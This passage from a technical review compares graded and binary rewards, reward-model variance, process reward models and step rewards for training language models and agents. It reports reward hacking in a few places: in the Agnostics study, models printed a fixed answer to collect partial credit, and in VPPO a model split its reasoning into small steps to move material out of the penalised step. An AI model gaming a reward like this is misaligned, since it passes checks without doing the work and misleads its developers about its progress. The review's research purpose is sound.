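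The binary reward was 1 for an answer of 117 and 0 for anything else. For the graded reward, a 32-billion-parameter language model read each finished rollout and looked for five milestones:

- setting up a valid algebraic approach (0.05)
- finding the right relationships between x and y (0.05)
- applying the limits of −100 and 100 correctly (0.10)
- counting the solutions correctly in at least one case (0.15)
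- subtracting the pair that appears in both cases (0.25)

Later milestones were worth more so that the model would gain little by stopping early. An answer of 117 earned 1 regardless of the milestones, and 118, which results from forgetting the overlap, earned 0.6. The program deducted 0.3 for repetitive reasoning that never reached the right answer and 0.5 for a missing final answer box. Clay and colleagues call this a dense process reward, but the milestones add up to one score per rollout, so in the terms used here it is a graded outcome reward.

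They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one already fine-tuned on the correct answer, and one already trained to avoid it. The table gives the share of 128 attempts that reached 117.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
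| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit greatly helped the original model. Fine-tuning on the answer first worked nearly as well, even with a binary reward. The gap between 86.7 and 92.2 per cent could be chance, since each figure comes from 128 attempts.

The model trained away from the answer still learned from the graded reward, and its average score rose to about 0.6, the most that any answer other than 117 could earn. But it never sampled 117, so it never received the full reward.

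Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model hardly ever produces. The AIME result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the starting model already succeeds 3.9 per cent of the time. At that rate, 47 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, so the model trained with pass-or-fail rewards might also have improved with more training. The experiment shows only that partial credit was much faster.

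It also involved only one problem, with no test on unseen ones. The milestones came from the known solution, and the reward was even designed with the most likely mistake in mind. Someone who knows a problem that well could write example solutions instead, though the trained model did find valid solutions that differed from the one used for fine-tuning.

### Closeness and exactness

Clay and colleagues also trained models to write a particular movie quotation. The binary reward required the exact words. The graded reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the quotation and n is the length of the longer of the two.

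Qwen3-1.7B initially produced the quotation 0.5 per cent of the time. Training raised this to 10.0 per cent with the binary reward and 48.8 per cent with the graded one. But when the model had first learned the quotation from examples, the binary reward raised the rate to 98.7 per cent, and the graded reward produced fewer exact matches. The quotation is 68 characters long, so correcting one wrong character raises the graded reward by only about 0.015.

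Here too, graded scores did not make up for a lack of coverage. The larger Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, and it stayed at zero with both rewards. After fine-tuning on examples, it started at 42.8 per cent and reached 100 per cent with the binary reward. On the same task, Qwen2-7B started at 3.5 per cent, made no visible progress for about 40 steps, and then reached 99.9 per cent with the binary reward. This is another reason to doubt that the AIME run had hit a hard limit.

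A developer can start training with a graded reward and finish with a binary one. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using puzzles from an old computer game about sorting robots, rewritten in an invented programming language. Their model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts. Training it with binary rewards brought no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised that share for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled, with less than 0.01 per cent of programs passing every test.

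Sun and colleagues then switched from the share of tests passed to the binary reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved nearly all of 100 unseen puzzles of the same kind. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a pass rate of 0.5 per cent would have meant about four successes per step. The case that graded rewards can get a model started is stronger here than in the AIME experiment, because this one used 742 training puzzles and a separate test set. However, all the puzzles came from one family, so the model could have solved most of them after discovering a single method.

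### Does it help to reward the share of tests passed?

On ordinary programming problems, the same kind of partial credit has helped less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with a binary reward in otherwise identical runs of 768 steps. The table gives the share of single attempts that passed every test on unseen problems, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

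| Model and algorithm | One attempt: binary | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: binary | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

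RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the first run, partial credit sped up early learning, but the binary reward soon caught up. Partial credit also didn't help the model solve harder problems. Of the 3,521 training problems, 774 remained unsolved with either reward, and only 97 were solved with one reward but not the other. Starting with partial credit and switching to a binary reward after 256 steps gave a single-attempt score of 40.6 per cent, the same as using a binary reward throughout.

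Among groups with any variation in scores, 77.5 per cent contained at least three different scores, so a shortage of distinct scores doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every rollout had failed and measured whether an update based on partial credit would make a known correct solution more likely. On average, it made almost no difference.

They favour the explanation that passing more tests often doesn't mean a program is closer to a solution. In one problem, a program must calculate, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A brute-force program that multiplied enormous integers passed 84 per cent of the tests before running out of time. Another program took a more useful approach but had a fixable mistake and failed every test. Training with partial credit made the model more likely to produce the brute-force program and less likely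 to produce the other one. Li and colleagues had a language model classify the failures and found this kind of conflict on 57.4 per cent of the 392 problems.

GRPO can make matters worse by enlarging small differences in score. If seven programs pass 50 per cent of the tests and one passes 52 per cent, the last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it alone had passed every test.

Researchers have tried other ways of combining test results. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives harder tests more weight, because scoring by the share of tests passed favours programs that pass many easy ones. Li and colleagues tried a similar weighting and got 40.4 per cent. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests passed before the first failure, so a program that passes half the tests before failing one earns only 0.25. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), programs earn more credit for passing tests with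 larger inputs. This reward equals the average of several pass-or-fail rewards with different cut-offs. It gave a smoother signal but no higher final solve rate.

*OceanCoder* (2026) found that partial credit helped a model learn to write simulations for ocean engineering. Its four-level reward distinguished programs that failed to run from programs that ran but did not meet the engineering requirements. Accuracy was 51.4 per cent with this reward, compared with 46.5 per cent with a binary reward and 46.8 per cent before reinforcement learning. The share of groups with a usable signal rose from 26.9 to 32.4 per cent. The binary reward did not improve accuracy, which left more room for partial credit to help.

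A similar idea failed in *Agnostics* (2025), which gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without errors but produced wrong output. The models learned to earn this reward by printing a fixed answer such as "0", and they solved fewer problems.

### When finer scores measure the goal itself

Verma advises making rewards continuous wherever possible, so that small improvements raise the model's reward. The advice works best when the score measures exactly what the developer wants. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this by training models to draw boxes around objects in pictures. Some models received the exact overlap with the correct box as their reward, while others received a pass-or-fail reward with the pass mark set at an overlap of 0.5 or 0.75. All did about equally well when the test required an overlap of only 0.5. At stricter standards, the models trained on pass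 marks did worse, and more rollouts did not help, because a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one had received the same reward.

Graded scores help less for short factual answers. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compared two rewards for a 3-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.0 per cent with a reward for exact matches and 48.2 per cent with a reward for word overlap.

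### Scores from reward models

The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that accuracy isn't enough, because the scores must also differ sufficiently among the answers the policy is likely to write. They measure this by reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy.

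When the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting model, so the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues show that it also can't grow quickly, and that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount increases at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely answers 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the second model's scores have 1/2,500 of the variance, so the minimum time to train with it is about 14 times longer. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can therefore raise the true reward faster. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward.

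The best reward model also depends on the policy. One that separates terrible answers from mediocre ones may help a weak model but give nearly identical scores to everything a strong model writes. The proofs about which reward model works better assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences and should offset some of the effect, but Razin and colleagues found the same pattern with it.

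Variance in reward scores is useful only if it reflects differences in quality. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a leading reward model score answers to a question asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, but Farah scored lower than Jack Sock, a wrong answer that got −18.8. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer one correct answer to another for no good reason.

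Their remedy is to make the scores coarser. They run the reward model four times with small parts randomly switched off to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then merge scores that are probably equivalent into clusters and use each cluster's rank as the reward. In 24 comparisons using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the coarser rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10, with no clear difference in the other 14. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with three runs per setting. One of those 14 averages fell from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent because a run collapsed.

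In some cases, coarser scores only reduced the damage done by training. With one reward model, accuracy on MATH after training was 45.9 per cent with coarser scores and 39.5 per cent with finer ones, but the language model had scored 47.2 per cent before training. *Echo-N1* (2025) likewise found that discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones for training empathetic dialogue and delayed reward hacking.

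### Letting a verifier set the band

A hybrid reward uses a verifier to separate right answers from wrong ones and a reward model to rank the answers within each group. Tao and colleagues rescale the reward model's scores to a number s between 0 and 1, separately for accepted and rejected answers, and compute

reward = −α + 2α·s for a rejected answer

reward = 1 − β + 2β·s for an accepted answer

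With α and β both at 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model therefore can't score a rejected answer above an accepted one, but it can still provide a training signal when all the answers fail.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers. On tests with easily checked answers, the hybrid averaged 62.0 per cent, compared with 58.3 for the verifier alone and 56.4 for the reward model alone. On tests with answers that are hard to check, the hybrid averaged 66.3, the verifier 57.1 and the reward model 54.6. When the training problems were also hard to check, training with the verifier alone slightly lowered the model's score on the easily checked tests, from 48.2 before reinforcement learning to 47.4. The reward model alone raised it to 55.1 and the hybrid to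 56.8, so most of the hybrid's gain came from the reward model.

Grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the right ones, as expected if graded scores help mainly by providing a signal in groups where every answer is wrong. Narrow score bands worked best on easily checked problems. Using a reward model about ten times larger made little difference.

The band gives limited protection. If the verifier rejects a correct answer, the reward model can raise it only to the top of the rejected group. If the verifier rejects every answer, the reward model alone determines the update, and standard GRPO would scale even a narrow band of scores up to full-sized advantages.

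### Rewarding honest confidence

A correctness mark also treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike. A model that guesses when it is unsure sometimes earns a reward, whereas one that declines to answer never does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, address this by having the model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

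where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. A correct answer given with 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90 per cent confidence but only −0.01 at 10 per cent.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60 per cent confidence and 0.20 if it states 100 per cent. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

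Some confidence scores lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has an even chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scores such as the Brier score can avoid this problem.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed to create uncertainty. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for an ordinary correctness reward. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary reward. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary reward and 0.40 before training.

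The verifier still marks each answer only as right or wrong. The reward becomes graded because the program compares that mark with the model's stated confidence in the answer, so even a group of answers that are all wrong can produce a signal if the confidences differ. That signal teaches the model to be less sure of those answers, but it doesn't indicate what the right answer was.

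## How are rewards for individual reasoning steps produced?

A verifier can mark a finished answer by comparing it with a known solution, but there is usually nothing to compare an unfinished one with, so rewarding a single step requires another way of judging it. Some methods measure whether the step is correct. Others estimate the chance that the answer will be right after the step is added, called the value, or how much the step changed that chance, called its progress.

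### Human labels of correctness

The earliest step scores came from people. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared them with outcome labels on school-level mathematics. Final performance was similar, but feedback on steps reduced how often models reached right answers through wrong reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels.

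A fine-tuned version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, one step per line. Labellers marked each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions selected in this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly selected ones.

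Training used the labels only up to the first mistake. The step labels for a correct solution therefore contain the same information as an outcome label, and those for a wrong solution also give the location of the first error. The process reward model (PRM) learned to predict, after the last token of each step, the probability that the step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so a ten-step solution with a probability of 0.95 at every step scores about 0.60.

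Lightman and colleagues then used the PRM to choose the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2 per cent of its choices were correct. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM chose correctly 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. A smaller experiment used the same solutions for both kinds of training, with the large PRM in place of human labellers, and step labels produced better results at every dataset size.

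All these gains came from choosing among finished answers. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are evidence that step labels produce a better reward model. They don't show that a policy learns more from step rewards. A policy in training can also change how it writes to get higher scores from the reward model.

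### Counting successful completions

People can't label new solutions every time the policy changes. *Math-Shepherd*, a method from 2023, generates the labels automatically. It takes a partial answer, has a language model finish it N times, and counts the successes:

estimated value after step k = completions that reach the right answer / N

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one made by random sampling. Developers usually then train a PRM to predict the estimates, so that they can score a new answer without generating more completions. The estimates are percentages, whereas human labels are 0 or 1, and the PRM in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) learns to predict the percentage itself at the end of each line.

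*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used step rewards of this kind with PPO to raise Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. These gains are measured against the model before reinforcement learning, so they include any improvement an outcome reward alone would have produced. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier automatic step rewards improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2 per cent.

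These labels take a lot of computation, since an answer with ten steps and eight completions per step requires 80 completions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes OmegaPRM, which needs fewer because it finds the first error by binary search. If completions from the middle of an answer still succeed, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. An answer with 16 steps then needs about four rounds of completions instead of 16. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses no completions. It trains a verifier on outcomes to predict, from any partial answer, whether the final answer will be right, then labels steps by the relative change in that prediction. FreePRM, one of the methods in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), derives provisional step labels from the outcome alone.

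### From the chance of success to progress

Setlur and colleagues object that a value mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. A poor step in a promising answer can have a higher value than an excellent step in a weak one. They propose to reward the difference:

progress of step k = value after step k − value before step k

This difference is the step's advantage. PPO already uses its critic to estimate advantages from such differences. Shen and colleagues show that the estimate is right on average if the critic is exact, but that errors in a learned critic carry over into the estimate.

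Suppose a problem reads: "Subtract 3 from a number, double the result, and take that away from 5. This leaves 1. What is the number?" The answer is 5. A model that solves the problem half the time writes the four steps below.

| Step | Correctness label | Value afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | Correct | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Writes 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 | Correct | 0.75 | +0.25 |
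| 3. Expands this to 5 − 2x − 6 = 1 | Wrong | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 4. Solves the new equation and answers −1 | None, as labels stop at the first mistake | 0 | −0.25 |

The first step is correct but unhelpful. The third step contains the mistake, but its value is still 0.25 because a quarter of the completions correct the wrong sign. The algebra in the fourth step is valid for the equation the model wrote, but the step gives the answer, so the mistake can no longer be corrected. An outcome reward would penalise all four steps equally, including the useful second one.

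A wrong step can also be harmless. If the model had said after step 2 that the number must be greater than 10, but never used that claim, a labeller would have marked the step negative. The step's progress would have been zero, because the chance of success would have stayed at 0.75.

The progress scores add up to −0.50, which is the final value of 0 minus the starting value of 0.50. The values in between cancel, so a model gains nothing by restating the problem five times. If each step were rewarded with its value instead of the change in value, each restatement would add another 0.50.

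### Choosing the model that finishes the answers

The value of a partial answer depends on which model has to finish it, and Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover. If the policy is its own prover, adding its exact progress to the reward gives the same expected update as the outcome reward alone, because the policy gradient already weights each step by its advantage on average. Very weak and very strong provers give nearly every step a progress of zero, because the weak ones almost always fail and the strong ones almost always succeed, whatever the step. When Setlur and colleagues used values from strong provers as rewards, the trained policies only rephrased the question.

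One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to let the policy make K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a step raises p from 0.05 to 0.15, its measured progress is 0.10 with one attempt, 0.29 with four and 0.19 with 32. If a step raises p from 0.50 to 0.60, its measured progress is 0.10 with one attempt and 0.04 with four. Extra attempts therefore increase the measured progress when the policy is weak and reduce it when the policy is already fairly strong. In experiments that used the scores to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

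For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict the prover's progress at each step and added its predictions to the outcome reward. They tested this on MATH with two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, both already trained on example solutions. Accuracy rose by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. Both finished more than 7 points above the same model trained with outcome rewards only, and they matched its accuracy in about one-sixth as many reinforcement learning iterations. This comparison excludes the computation used to sample completions for training the progress model.

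The best prover for both policies was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and both policies outperformed it within a few updates. The larger policy therefore can't have improved just by imitating a stronger model. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, because rewarding progress makes a useful step more likely even when the rest of the answer fails. Consistent with this, the smaller policy trained on progress solved more problems than the one trained on outcomes when each had up to 128 attempts. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the model had before reinforcement learning.

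### Token scores from a model trained on outcomes

The progress model in these experiments stayed fixed while the policy changed. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), Cui, Yuan and colleagues wanted a PRM they could update throughout training, to limit reward hacking. They estimate that Monte Carlo labels take about ten times as many rollouts as outcome labels, which makes constant relabelling impractical. Their method, PRIME, instead gets token scores from a reward model trained only on outcome labels, an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024).

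The reward model is an ordinary language model that starts as a copy of the policy. A second copy stays frozen as the reference. The score of an answer y is

r(y) = β · log [π_reward(y) / π_reference(y)]

Training treats σ(r(y)) as the predicted probability that the answer is correct, and adjusts the reward model to move it towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, this splits into one score per token:

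r(yₜ) = β · log [π_reward(yₜ | earlier text) / π_reference(yₜ | earlier text)]

Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the reward model gives a token probability 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.15, the token scores 0.05 × log 2 ≈ 0.035. At the start of training, every token scores zero because the two models are identical.

A positive score means a model trained to favour correct answers assigns the token a higher probability than the reference does. The running total acts as an estimate of value on a logarithmic scale, and each token's score is a kind of progress. But training only constrains the total. If a correct answer needs a total of 2, the loss on that answer is the same whether the points come from the decisive line or from the punctuation. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises this problem and cites evidence that such scores can depend on superficial features of the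 wording. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found no further improvement from adding step-level training data, but it tested this by choosing among finished answers, which may not depend much on how the score is divided among tokens.

Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the token scores to the verifier's reward. The baseline was RLOO with the verifier's reward alone. PRIME reached the baseline's training reward in 40 per cent of the steps and ended with a reward 6.9 per cent higher. Average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks was 28.8 per cent before reinforcement learning. After 240 steps, it was 41.0 per cent with PRIME and 36.9 per cent with the baseline. Each PRIME step took 28 per cent longer by the published timings, mostly because PRIME also trains the reward model, but it still reached the baseline's reward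 in about half the time.

The PRIME paper also tried using the running total as a baseline, in place of PPO's critic, instead of as a reward. This did much worse, so PRIME's gain doesn't come only from a less noisy advantage estimate.

### The policy's own probability of the answer

A still cheaper method uses the policy itself as the judge. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, insert the known correct answer y* at the end of each step and read off the probability that the policy gives it:

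Cₖ = π(y* | prompt, steps 1 to k)

ΔCₖ = Cₖ − Cₖ₋₁

This takes one extra pass of each rollout through the model, with no completions and no second model. Each token's advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group mean, plus 1.2 times the ΔC of that token's step.

If the four-step answer above is in a group where two of eight rollouts are right, its outcome advantage is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If the policy's probability of the right answer changed by the same amounts as the table's values, the four steps would get advantages of −0.25, +0.05, −0.85 and −0.55. The update would make the correct equation slightly more likely even though the final answer was wrong, and it would penalize the wrong expansion most.

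In practice, Cₖ differs from the value because it measures the chance of producing the right answer without further reasoning. Setting up a good equation can greatly improve the chance of eventual success while leaving the answer as hard to guess as before. The method also suits problems with one short reference answer better than programs or proofs, which can be correct in many forms.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The middle column is for GRPO with rewards from an existing PRM, Skywork.

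| Model | GRPO | GRPO with a trained PRM | GRPO-VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.0% | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.2% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 11.1% | not tested | 11.7% |

These gains are small, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model got worse on one of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024, falling from 18.3 to 15.0 per cent. The effect on length is clearer, with the two Qwen models' answers 11 and 14 per cent shorter than with GRPO, as one would expect if steps that add nothing no longer get full credit for a right answer.

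Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model with each signal separately. Accuracy on MATH was 72.0 per cent with both signals, 68.8 per cent with the outcome reward alone and 50.1 per cent with the step signal alone. The policy's own confidence evidently helps when combined with checking the answer, but works much less well as a replacement for it.

They compared the sign of ΔC with the human labels in PRM800K, leaving out neutral steps. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.75 and 0.80 for models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. This score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the steps were correct, because a method that labeled every step correct could also score high if most of them were.

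### Where does a step begin?

Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line, and many later methods also split answers at line breaks. This works less well for reasoning models, which may write thousands of lines, abandon an approach and correct a mistake long after making it. *OPV* (2025) instructs its judge to count a step that revises earlier work as correct if the revision is accurate and reasonable. Cui and colleagues score tokens instead of defining steps, partly because even a failed attempt can help by ruling out an approach.

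Other methods choose the boundaries automatically. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe some that merge neighbouring steps and one that divides answers according to the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues find the 5 per cent of tokens where the policy is least certain what to write next, and form steps that each contain about four of these tokens. The policy learned faster and became more accurate with these steps than with steps of equal length. Steps with two uncertain tokens gave more precise feedback but took so much extra computation that training made less progress in the same time.

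### How noisy are the labels?

The standard error of a value estimated from N completions is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

With eight completions and a true chance of success of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.18. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is about 0.25, as large as the progress of the useful second step in the example. Cutting the error to 0.09 would take 64 completions per step. A PRM can average out some of this noise by learning from many similar steps. Setlur and colleagues found that a small sampling budget was better used to cover more partial answers, and a large one to sample more completions from each.

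Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. A completion that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as a success. Labels made with one model's completions can also be wrong for a different policy, because a step that one model can build on may be useless to another. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that because the usual training losses fit each label separately, they depend heavily on precise labels, which are hard to get. It proposes training the PRM to contrast better steps with worse ones, which depends less on exact values.

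### Step rewards for agents

The work of agents that use tools divides more naturally into steps, because each action ends with a response from a website, a program or a user. Credit assignment is also harder for these agents, since a single reward may follow a long series of actions.

Several of the methods above have versions for agents. IGPO rewards each turn for raising the probability of the known answer, much as GRPO-VPS does. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) computes PRIME's log-ratio once per action. It trains the reward model on pairs of runs at the same task, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each run's summed step scores, so it doesn't need PRIME's pass-or-fail outcomes. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole conversational turns in tasks such as mathematics tutoring, because token scores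 derived from a single outcome are noisy and often generalise poorly.

In robotics, *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) trains a classifier to distinguish actions in successful episodes from actions in failed ones. It adds the logarithm of the classifier's odds, up to a limit, to the outcome reward. This made fine-tuning a large robot-control model about twice as fast, but the paper does not test the method on language-model agents.

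Another method, SPA-RL, divides the final reward among the steps. A model gives each step a score r̂ₜ between −1 and 1, and training minimises

(Σ r̂ₜ − R)²

where R is the final reward. As with PRIME, only the sum has to be right, so an unhelpful action can get credit that belongs to another one.

*RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to find good runs but not to train the final agent. It first trains a temporary copy of the agent on step rewards and uses that copy to collect runs. It then replaces the step rewards on those runs with the actual outcomes. The original agent trains on a mixture of one-eighth collected runs, chosen for their high rewards, and seven-eighths its own runs. After some updates, the cycle repeats from the improved agent. An inaccurate step score can therefore waste effort on unpromising runs, but it can't directly reward the final agent for failing.

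They tested the method with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Success rates were 5.7 percentage points higher than with outcome-reward GRPO on ALFWorld and 5.5 points higher on WebShop. They were 8.6 and 12 points higher than with PPO. Each update used the same number of runs as in the baselines, but the new method also required training the temporary agent and collecting its runs, so part of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

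## Does feedback on every step make learning provably easier?

For some problems, feedback on every step reduces the number of attempts a learner needs from about a million to a few dozen. For others, scoring only the finished answer provably works almost as well. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how often the learner already reaches good answers and what its steps have in common.

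### One path among a million

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each step offers two choices, and only one sequence of choices leads to the right answer. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. If a learner chooses at random and finds out only whether its final answer is right, each failure rules out just one sequence, and the learner will need about a million attempts, on average, to succeed once.

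Now suppose a checker marks each choice immediately. A learner that guesses at random on each step until the checker accepts its choice needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in total. If the checker reads complete attempts and points out the first mistake, a learner that remembers every correction needs at most 21 attempts, because each failure reveals the right choice for at least one more step.

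The outcome-only learner needs so many attempts because it starts by choosing at random. If it already chose correctly 90 per cent of the time at each step, it would get all 20 steps right in 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent of attempts. Step feedback would still help, but a success would take about eight attempts instead of a million.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a tree of H reasoning steps in which correct paths are rare. With an outcome reward, standard policy optimisation needs at least about 2ᴴ/H samples on average to learn a nearly optimal policy. If failed answers also earn a reward for the correct steps before their first mistake, it needs at most about H samples. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only how the number of samples grows with H.

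### Rewarding the good start of a failed answer

Liu and colleagues developed a training method based on this idea, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). A PRM scores the steps of each failed answer, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first mistake. Every token of a correct answer gets a value of 1. In a failed answer, tokens before the first mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group mean, which is calculated from the average token value of each answer.

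Suppose one of four answers is correct, and each of the other three goes wrong after 40 per cent of its tokens. Each failed answer has an average reward of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the group mean is (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4. Tokens in the correct answer get an advantage of +0.6. In the failed answers, tokens before the first mistake get +0.1 and those after it get −0.4. If all four answers had failed in this way, the tokens before the mistake would get +0.3 and those after it −0.2, whereas the group would provide no learning signal under GRPO.

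Failed answers often start well. In a sample of 3,000 studied by Liu and colleagues, 88 per cent had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average 34 per cent of the steps came before it. They also found that a model failed 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 on all 32 attempts, but could solve them when it continued from one of its own good openings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model got 32 further attempts from each opening, or up to about 1,000 per problem.

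The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. Two of the methods use step information but reduce it to one score per answer. The first mixes the average PRM score into the outcome reward, and the second grades failed answers by the share of steps before the first mistake.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Average PRM score | Share of correct steps | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
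| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

The one-score methods did worse than GRPO in five of six comparisons, so step information seems to help more when it affects the tokens it describes. VPPO's gains over GRPO were under 2 points, far from an exponential improvement. This is unsurprising because the theorem concerns problems that models very rarely solve, and these models solved 17 to 37 per cent of the problems before training. VPPO's gains were somewhat larger, at 2.5 to 6.6 points, when the test was to solve an AIME problem at least once in 128 attempts.

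In an early version, the model learned to split its reasoning into many small steps, which moved material out of the step that contained the mistake and into steps that earned a reward. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by not rewarding the last part of each good opening, but the method still depends on the model labelling its own steps.

### When total scores are enough

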